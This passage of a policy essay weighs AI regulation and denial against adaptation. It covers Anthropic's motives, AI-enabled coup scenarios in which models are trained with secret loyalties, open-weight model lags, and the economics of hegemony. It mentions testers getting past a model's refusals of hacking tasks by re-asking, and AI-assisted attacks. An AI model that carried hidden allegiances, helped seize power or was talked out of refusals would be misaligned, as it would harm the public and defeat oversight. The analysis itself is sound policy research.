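Amodei's description was slightly too generous, because a small company that trains a big enough model still has some duties. But few small companies can afford that much computing power, and the duties cost little. In the subscription example, exempting the small developers reverses the result: they stay in business, the price doesn't rise, and the large developer is $20 million worse off. SB 53 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to crush startups.

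A subtler version of the charge fits the law better. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. A law that requires what the leaders already do costs them very little, much like Salop and Scheffman's product standard, but any company that grows large enough to challenge them must also pay to comply. The legislators also wrote that smaller companies' models might eventually be dangerous enough to need further legislation, so the exemption for those companies may not last. Still, a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford to write a safety plan.

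SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose things. Amodei has also called for much stricter rules that would require the government to vet the most advanced systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would probably entrench his company and weaken its competitors. When the dispute resumed in August 2026, Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI," after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for approval. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026) reports both remarks in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

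Kahn agrees with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though restaurants have to follow many rules. The comparison is somewhat weak, because a city can lose a hundred restaurants without diners noticing, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Vetting only the most advanced models would delay the leaders most, as Amodei says. But a challenger would face the same delay once it was ready to overtake them, which is when competition would hurt them most.

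The next attack came from the opposite direction. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation," but it doesn't name a bill. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center's announcement says that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

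Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and the center thinks it wants too little. Both could be right about different bills, if the company prefers rules it can easily comply with and others can't. But the signers have their own interests. They include safety researchers and prominent mathematicians, but also Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts the open models that strict rules might limit, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company. By Yandle's reasoning, some of a bootlegger's opponents may be bootleggers too. Sacks's profession also depends on startups doing well.

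### How to tell a sincere motive from a commercial one

A company that cares about safety and one that only wants to hurt its competitors will often support the same rule. But when a rule would cost a company more than it would gain from its competitors' setbacks, only a company that cares about safety has a reason to support it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this logic to states, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise helps only if an aggressive government would lose too much by faking it. The paper describes two difficulties that also apply to companies. An actor's behavior while it is weak reveals little about what it would do with overwhelming power, and its intentions can change when its leaders do.

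Anthropic's record is mixed by this test. Asking for the small-company exemption counts only slightly in its favor, because the law costs so little. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. That is a real cost, but the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude by training on its answers. His support for limits on chip exports is weaker evidence, since Nvidia loses the sales. The commitment to pause could have been very expensive, and Anthropic dropped it. A sincere company might do the same if it thought that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful competitors, but a company that just wanted to win would also drop the commitment.

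He and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were also among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to find ways to slow frontier development, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. A real slowdown would do Anthropic a great deal of harm, but signing a statement in favor of one does it almost none until governments act on it.

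Better evidence would come from what the company's lobbyists ask for in private, whether its views change when it falls behind, and whether it supports strict limits on the internal use of unreleased models, which would hurt the leaders most. Historians could settle part of the question with internal records, as they have for Nixon's decision on germ weapons. Even good evidence about the founders would go out of date, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, is losing allies who helped make it.

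If a rule is good, its supporters' motives matter less than people on both sides suggest. A hospital is just as safe from a computer attack if the company that reported the flaw wanted to embarrass a competitor. Motives matter more for what happens next, because a company with a commercial motive will press for convenient definitions and exemptions, and will stop supporting the rule once it starts to hurt the company's business. Legislators can guard against this without knowing anyone's motives by having an independent party set the tests and making sure newcomers can pass them at a reasonable cost.

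Sincere motives can make entrenchment worse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said his former colleagues understood the danger but were racing because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. People who believe that have a sincere reason to want their own company to stay ahead permanently.

### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

A few people inside a government or an AI company could use the strongest AI to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought.

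Their argument starts from the fact that every ordinary coup depends on many people. A general needs soldiers who will fire and officials who will keep working, and a dictator needs them for as long as he rules. Any of them can refuse, desert or warn someone. In August 1991, hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet government and failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection against coups.

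The Forethought report describes three ways it could happen:

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A president or general replaces people with AI systems that obey him, including when he breaks the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains a hidden allegiance into a model. The army or the civil service later adopts it, and the model may pass the allegiance on to the systems that it helps to build.
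- *Exclusive access.* A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Nobody else can match it, and they may not even know that it exists.

Capability restrictions most directly affect exclusive access. A government that hides its best model from terrorists also hides it from judges, legislators and journalists. A company that keeps a dangerous model for internal use, as cautious people often recommend, gives its executives an advantage that outsiders can't measure.

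To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI must never help anyone seize power illegitimately. Developers would train models to follow that rule even when ordered to break it by the company's chief executive or a head of state, and governments would write it into their contracts. Outside auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and tight internal security would stop any one person from altering a model unnoticed. Companies would also tell outsiders what their systems can do and how they use their computing power. Several independent institutions would have access to the strongest systems, so no small group had a monopoly.

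Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the most extreme versions need AI that can replace most of an army. The reasoning is still persuasive, because it relies on a well-known fact about coups and an existing trend in AI. The checks are harder to count on, because a president who plans to keep power illegally won't ask for a model that refuses to help him. Legislators would therefore have to make the rules before anyone knew who stood to lose from them.

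Existing law does little to address this. The internal-use reports required by California's SB 53 cover catastrophic risks. The law defines these as mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage when a model helps to make weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision or escapes control. This definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it would usually exclude an executive's use of a model to gain political influence. The reports go confidentially to a single state office and are exempt from the state's public records law.

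### Countries that are shut out

The simplest complaint about restrictions between states is that they make other countries dependent. After Washington briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the British government began to study what would happen if it lost the best American models altogether, according to a *Financial Times* story that Kahn summarizes. It worried that productivity would fall and that companies would be easier to hack. Unlike most countries, Britain is one of America's closest allies and has money to spend on alternatives, including a £500 million fund for its own AI industry.

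The worry about hacking matters because denial can take away tools for defense. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. It gave the model to selected organizations first so they could fix the flaws. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call these organizations "a privileged class of defenders." The policy also helped outsiders, since a fix to a common browser protects everyone who installs it. But a bank in Nairobi that wrote its own software would have to find the flaws in it without help, perhaps while facing attackers with better tools.

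Other complaints concern wealth and self-government. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, mention the European Union's wish for "digital sovereignty" and a warning by Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, that AI will leave most of the world further behind. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, objects to a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral has a commercial reason to object, but a French official could make the same point without a commercial motive.

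McBride and Thierer reply that the alternative to American leadership is Chinese leadership, which would be worse for democracy and free expression. Many governments would agree but might still want a say in how America uses its lead, since a dominant state can coerce the countries it protects.

America's adversaries have more to fear. Patell and Guest think a foreign government might attack the United States first if it believed AI was about to give the Americans the power to destroy it. What that government believes matters more than whether AI could provide that power. Keeping the capability in private hands may not reassure anyone, since Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind as part of American state power.

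China has offered the excluded countries an alternative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal promises international cooperation and shared technology, which appeals to governments that Washington has treated as second-tier. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn similar complaints for decades.

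Dodge and Hochberg see the organization as a way for China to write the rules, obtain technology and slow the United States. They wrote that part of their article largely with Claude, Anthropic's own model, and they favor denying AI to China as broadly as possible. They are probably right that China's motives are selfish, but its offer can still attract members, and will attract more if the United States offers nothing. A country that joins and builds on Chinese models and chips also becomes harder for American controls to reach. Too much denial could therefore weaken both the leader's long-run position and everyone's ability to agree on safeguards.

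### The case against wide access

Spreading AI would weaken the leader's monopoly, but it would also help people who are worse than the leader. A repressive government can use an open-weight model to read its citizens' messages, and a terrorist can remove the model's safeguards. Even hosted access has helped attackers. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that its coding tool had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in a Chinese state-sponsored group's espionage campaign against about 30 targets, about four of which were breached.

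Wide access may do little to spread power. Amodei argued in August 2026 that open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because people need a lot of computing power to train and run them. But a small country with a free copy has a model that nobody can switch off, which may be what it wants most.

The Forethought report partly avoids this conflict by proposing to give the strongest systems to several institutions rather than to everyone. A legislature, a court and a competing company can check a president without anyone publishing the weights. Extending the idea to other countries is harder because each additional government with full access might leak or abuse the model.

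### Sharing the benefits and limiting the danger

Some proposals would share many of AI's benefits with other countries without sharing all of its capabilities. Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish three things that a leader could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. The "Chips for Peace" proposal would give countries a share of the benefits only if they regulate AI at home. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause," under which an AI company would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

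Dodge and Hochberg draw a warning from Atoms for Peace, a program President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and some of the people trained through such arrangements ended up in weapons programs. The risk depends heavily on what the leading power shares.

| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Could the recipient misuse it? |
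|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments | Only indirectly |
| Finished products, such as vaccines and software repairs | No | Rarely |
| Hosted access to a model | Yes, at once | Yes, but the host can watch for it |
| Advanced chips | Not easily after delivery | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes, and the recipient can remove safeguards |

Finished products are the best thing to share by these standards, because they do little harm and nobody can withdraw them, but the recipient still can't make the next one. Hosted access lets a country do its own work, but the leader can cut it off during a trade dispute. Chips and weights give real independence but carry the most risk.

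A leader could make hosted access more dependable by limiting its own right to withdraw it. A treaty might require months of notice before a cutoff, allow cutoffs only for listed kinds of misuse, and have an outside panel settle disputes. Belfield's chip agreement also gives countries a way to regain access. A government interested mainly in entrenchment would refuse such limits because it would lose some of its power to threaten its customers.

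## The view that denial fails and societies should adapt

Who gains from scarcity matters less if nobody can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long. Some critics of denial think any given AI capability becomes cheap too quickly to stay scarce. They would put the effort into resilience instead, so that a society can withstand attackers who already have the capability.

### Why a fixed capability gets harder to guard

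Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's program. She agrees with them that terrorists will try to use AI for attacks that could kill thousands or millions of people, but she objects to denial as a lasting remedy.

Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so a government that wants to follow the frontier can watch the few companies that can afford it. Preventing misuse involves a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox stays just as dangerous after better models appear. The first such model may be very expensive to train, but each later one costs less. Toner writes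 that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

She illustrates what this does to enforcement by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first inspectors could monitor large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

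Toner limits her argument to misuse. She thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but could realistically reduce the number of actors able to train frontier models. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than they are.

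### How long the lag is now

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better. The test was lenient, since an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the gap to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general lag is not obviously shrinking.

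Hacking is a more direct test of danger. In July 2026 AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, got as far as a Claude model released less than seven months before it, though the network had no active defenders. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few other hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag in October at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the lag may not have changed since July.

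Open models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, based on the developers' advertised prices. Prices have been falling quickly for closed models too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score on standard tests has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while a separate analysis by Epoch AI finds an annual drop by a factor of 9 to 900, depending on the task. The steepest declines were recent and may not last. In August 2025 Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year, which suggests that Toner's figure of a couple of years may be too long.

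*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) projects this trend into the future. It assumes that someone with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, and calculates how much worse that model would be than the best one at predicting text. The difference shrinks until that person can run the largest model available. But two models that are almost equally good at predicting text could still differ greatly in a difficult skill, such as planning a long attack.

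### How long a high price keeps a capability out of reach

An attacker who has to train a model from scratch faces a longer wait. If the training costs *C* today, the attacker can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait in years is

*t* = ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*f*)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Hardware also does about 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year, so the total cost of reaching that performance falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

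Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train and a terrorist group has $1 million. The cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can afford it, which takes ln(1000) / 1.25, or about 5.5 years. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, gives a range of 3.3 to 8.2 years.

If export controls force the group to pay ten times the normal price for computing power, the delay grows by 2.3 / 1.25, or about 1.8 years, whatever the model cost at the start. Doubling that increase would take a price 100 times normal. The table repeats the calculation for faster declines, including a factor of 60, the top of the range that Barnett cites for better methods.

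| Yearly fall in training cost | Wait for a thousandfold fall | Delay added by a tenfold price increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 5.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 7 months |

But the group doesn't need to train a model if a richer developer publishes an equally capable one. At the current lag, it would wait about half a year instead of five and a half years. Falling costs alone would leave governments a few years of useful denial at the slower rates. Denial ends much sooner because well-funded companies give their models away. If all of them kept their weights private and secure from theft, the longer waits in the table would apply. The United States could require this of American companies, but Chinese companies could keep publishing.

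### What the chip controls have held back

China is short of computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

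Huawei has plenty of electricity, but its chips are worse than Nvidia's and it has fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

This shortage has not produced a similar lag in capability. If the size of a country's largest data center limited its best model, methods that improve by a factor of 2.7 a year would take more than two and a half years to make up a fourteenfold disadvantage. But the best Chinese model was only about three months behind in December 2026. One data center is a poor measure of a country's resources, and Chinese developers have also used rented and smuggled chips. Some have learned from the outputs of American models. The controls have not kept today's capabilities from anyone who can download a Chinese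 model, though they may matter more for how many customers Chinese companies can serve, or for future models that need much larger clusters.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

A government that still wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict much more than chips. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the price in liberty would be too high. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable dangers could justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a matter of degree and judge an intervention by three criteria:

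1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and nobody has yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive remedy is available.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model burdens its developer and its law-abiding users in order to stop a few criminals.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

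An intervention that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release as fairly ordinary and chip export controls as modest. The chip rule of November 2026 is harder to justify by their third criterion, because the Commerce Department skipped the usual public comment. They worry most that if modest measures failed, governments would require licenses for every capable model, ban open weights, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of denial to say in advance where they would stop.

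They also think denial is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had counted on it would have no other defenses ready. Hendrycks and his co-authors might reply that they propose controls on chips, weights and the use of models, but an attacker needs to get past only one of them. Resilience, by contrast, gives society several separate chances to stop an attack. To cause a pandemic, an attacker with a capable model must still buy materials, grow a pathogen and get past doctors who are looking for outbreaks.

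Kapoor and Narayanan's position is harder to defend when a published model reliably helps people make a new pathogen. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, so their criteria put the burden of proof on the government without ruling out a ban. They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies.

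### The dispute over encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan cite export controls on encryption as an example of a restriction that the government had to abandon. For most of the Cold War, American intelligence agencies dominated the field, and the law treated encryption products as weapons that required an export license. Academics published strong encryption methods in the 1970s, including RSA, but few people owned a computer that could run them comfortably until about 1990.

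In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years under the Arms Export Control Act, then dropped the case. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with RSA code. PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the files.

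Software companies could usually export only weakened encryption with a 40-bit secret key. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student broke a message in eight days by trying possible keys, using spare time on about 120 computers. Buyers abroad wanted stronger encryption, and foreign companies sold it to them. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority unlock private conversations, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it. After several defeats in court, the Clinton administration lifted most of the export controls in January 2000.

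The export controls did slow the spread of strong encryption. Many ordinary products had weak encryption throughout the 1990s, as the intelligence agencies presumably wanted. The controls also did unintended damage. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, so a rule aimed at foreigners was still exposing Americans fifteen years after it ended.

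Like encryption software, a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy and many businesses want. But a frontier model is much harder to make, because it takes thousands of chips and a company that a government can find, whereas Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself. Officials therefore have a better chance of delaying AI than they had with encryption.

Encryption and AI differ more in what happens when controls fail. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so the collapse of the controls made online shopping and banking safer. A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and one that can design a pathogen may help attackers far more. The encryption dispute is good evidence that governments struggle to hold back useful software, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome if controls on AI fail.

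### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes making better use of the delay. She calls the time between when a capability reaches the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", because defenders know during that time what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing a capability's spread, or by forecasting the capability so that work on defenses starts before anyone has it.

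For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the newest AI into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. She does not think that frontier models will provide enough protection just by outmatching older ones. Even if a model finds every flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital still has to pay somebody to fix them.

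Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the history of software testing. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it crashes, have long found flaws on a scale no human could. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool because software makers had deeper access to their own systems. But unlike a fuzzer, an AI agent built on a language model can find a flaw, break in and move through a network without a skilled person in charge, so an attacker needs less expertise than before.

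Attackers were already using such agents by the fall of 2026. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were running software that security firms had designed for test attacks, using either "cheap, capable open models" or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human hackers, and they cost little. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

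The NCSC's account supports both halves of the case for adaptation. Denial had failed, since attackers had open models and had found ways around the limits on closed ones. Defense was still possible, because none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But the victims had heard that advice for years without following it. Such neglect is more dangerous when agents can search everything, because they can find in minutes a forgotten password or an exposed connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A week later the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier progress had changed the risk for every organization.

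Large software makers have been quicker to adapt. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Fixes also do no good until people install them, and a neglected school or clinic can take much longer to install one than Mozilla takes to write it.

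### Patching software and preparing for a pandemic

A few months can be enough to repair important software. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think its owners may have needed only a few weeks with Anthropic's Mythos, which Project Glasswing gave them early. They warn that this was an easy case. Defenses against a pandemic, such as vaccines, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, take far longer to build, and they doubt that any country could ever fully protect itself from engineered pathogens.

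The COVID-19 pandemic shows how long adaptation can take. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Testing and approval still took until December, even though researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. Those eleven months are longer than most measurements of the present lag, and they began only once the virus was known. An attacker could choose a virus that existing vaccines don't cover.

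Toner accepts that work on biological defenses must start early. She thought the adaptation buffer for models able to help novices make known pathogens had begun by 2025, because AI developers could already foresee such models. More than a year of that buffer has now passed. The defenses she lists include drugs that work against many viruses and a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have been trying to develop for decades.

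Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps between getting advice from an AI and carrying out an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures also restrict access, but to physical goods, so they avoid the problem of software that anyone can copy. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, and small machines that let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories could weaken it.

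More time does not guarantee better preparation. The United States used up much of its emergency stock of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not properly replaced it when COVID-19 arrived more than a decade later.

### Where denial helps adaptation

Some simple arithmetic shows when a delay is worth having. Let *D* be the number of months it takes to build a defense, *W* the warning before the capability first appears, and *T* the lag before attackers get it. People are then exposed for

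*D* − (*W* + *T*) months

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose a browser maker needs three months to find its flaws and get the fixes to users. With a lag of six months and no warning, it finishes in time, and a longer lag would add nothing. A vaccine program that needs 36 months and gets 6 months of warning would leave people exposed for two years. If denial stretched the lag from 6 months to 18, it would cut the exposure in half. (All these numbers are invented.)

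Denial is thus most useful where defenses are slow to build, as in biology, but it is wasted if nobody builds them. In that case *D* has no limit, and the delay only postpones the attack. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is another reason to be more careful with biology than with hacking.

Once the defenses exist, denial and adaptation start to substitute for each other. In the earlier model of a leader's choices, enforcement cost 200 and prevented 600 in harm, because each new owner of the technology could do 1,000 in harm. If better defenses cut that figure to 300, enforcement would prevent only 180, less than it costs, and the leader would do better to stop enforcing.

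The two sides may be closer than they sound. Toner favors the present practice of keeping frontier models private for a time before similar open ones appear. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only something limited, such as delaying open releases by a year or two or stopping China from stealing American models. She thinks they damage their credibility by arguing as if they wanted permanent control. Very fast progress could defeat either approach, and she is not optimistic about the outcome if several new threats arrive within a few years.

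Ending a restriction once a particular defense is ready would partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where to stop. For example, a government might keep models that are good at designing viruses away from the public until every major DNA supplier screens its orders. A leading AI power that profits from scarcity would have a motive to keep the restriction even after the defense was ready, so someone else should decide when it is.

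## Whether a dominant state supplies rules that benefit others

Few outsiders are strong enough to dictate when a leading state lifts a restriction. Some scholars of international politics think the rest of the world can still benefit from such a state. A *hegemon*, a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for others, may keep order for everyone because it gains so much from order. *Hegemonic stability theory* is the claim that international order is most likely when one dominant state supplies and enforces it. The theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression.

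### Kindleberger on the 1930s

Charles Kindleberger, an economist at MIT, helped design the Marshall Plan, which paid for much of Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War. In a 1973 book, he blamed the length and depth of the Depression on a lack of leadership. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, writes that Kindleberger expected a leading country to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when business is bad, and supply emergency cash in a crisis.

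Britain had stabilized the world economy before the First World War, but by 1929 it no longer could, and the United States, which could, refused. *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976) describes how Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, when many other countries raised theirs too. American lenders cut back their credit in the late 1920s. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold just before an international conference meant to repair the monetary system. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer."

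### When one state will pay for everyone

Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a *public good*, meaning that all countries benefit from it, even those that did not help provide it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Each country hopes that another will provide such a good, and if they all wait, nobody gets it.

The economist Mancur Olson had described an exception in a 1965 book on collective action. One member of a group will supply a public good alone if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the entire cost. If the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, a member that receives a fraction *F* of the benefit will pay when

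*F* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a good is worth 100 to the world and costs 30. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit gets 40, so it gains 10 even if it pays the full cost, and the other states get the remaining 60 without paying. A state that receives 20 percent would lose 10 by paying alone. In a world of five such states, none would pay for the good alone, even though all of them want it.

Even a state willing to supply rules that benefit others tends to do less than would be best for the world. A state that receives 40 percent of the global benefit would refuse an extra measure that cost it 10 and was worth 20 to the world, because its own gain would be only 8.

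In *collective action*, Olson (2008) wrote that the largest member of a group usually contributes more than its share while the small ones free-ride, which he called the "exploitation of the great by the small." Olson and Richard Zeckhauser had found the same tendency in military alliances.

### Leaders who pay and leaders who collect

Kindleberger's hegemon is benevolent because it pays and lets others benefit without contributing. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner kept his idea but assumed that a dominant state acts in its own interest. Such a hegemon may force other countries to contribute.

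Coercion can make it worthwhile for a dominant state to supply a good, but other countries benefit only while the state takes less from them than the good gives them. The state with a 20 percent share could supply the good by collecting a little over 10 from the others, who would still be far better off because they receive 80. However, a state that can collect 10 can probably collect more, and if it took 90, the others would be worse off than with no order at all.

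Krasner explains that a large country can collect from smaller ones because trade makes up a smaller part of its economy, so it loses less if trade stops. It can therefore threaten to close its market, which a small country can't credibly do. Britain used both rewards and force in the 19th century. It repealed its tariffs on grain and offered European farmers access to its growing market, but it also intervened often in Latin America and forced India into the system without giving Indians a say in whether British rules were good for them.

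### Two objections from Snidal, and one from Keohane

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that both versions of the theory assume that the benefits of order are public goods and that states cannot act collectively, so one state has to provide order.

Many supposed public goods don't qualify as public goods because a government can exclude people from them. Free trade is the standard example, since a country can put a tariff on one neighbor's goods and not on another's. Hausken and Plümper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, accept this but add that exclusion costs money because somebody has to watch for cheating and punish it. They therefore place open trade between a public good and a private one.

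A small group of states can also supply the good without a hegemon. Two states with 20 percent shares would each receive 20 from a good that costs 30, so either would lose by supplying it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays 15 and comes out 5 ahead. Each can make its payment conditional on the other's, and neither has a reason to cheat, because the good disappears if either stops paying.

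This works less smoothly when more than one pair of states could supply the good. With five states of equal size, any two could supply it, and each would rather be one of the three that contribute nothing and gain 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a small group able to supply a good faces its own collective action problem, perhaps with added resentment of those who get the good free. Still, governments have managed it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin 2001) argues that a group of great powers took over the American role in the world economy in the mid-1970s.

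Snidal went further and claimed that a hegemon's decline could leave everyone better off. The extra measure that cost 10 and was worth 20 shows one way this might happen. The state with a 40 percent share refused it, but three states with 20 percent each would get a total of 12 from it, so they could profit by paying for it together. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline, but they thought Snidal had argued for this poorly and offered a different model.

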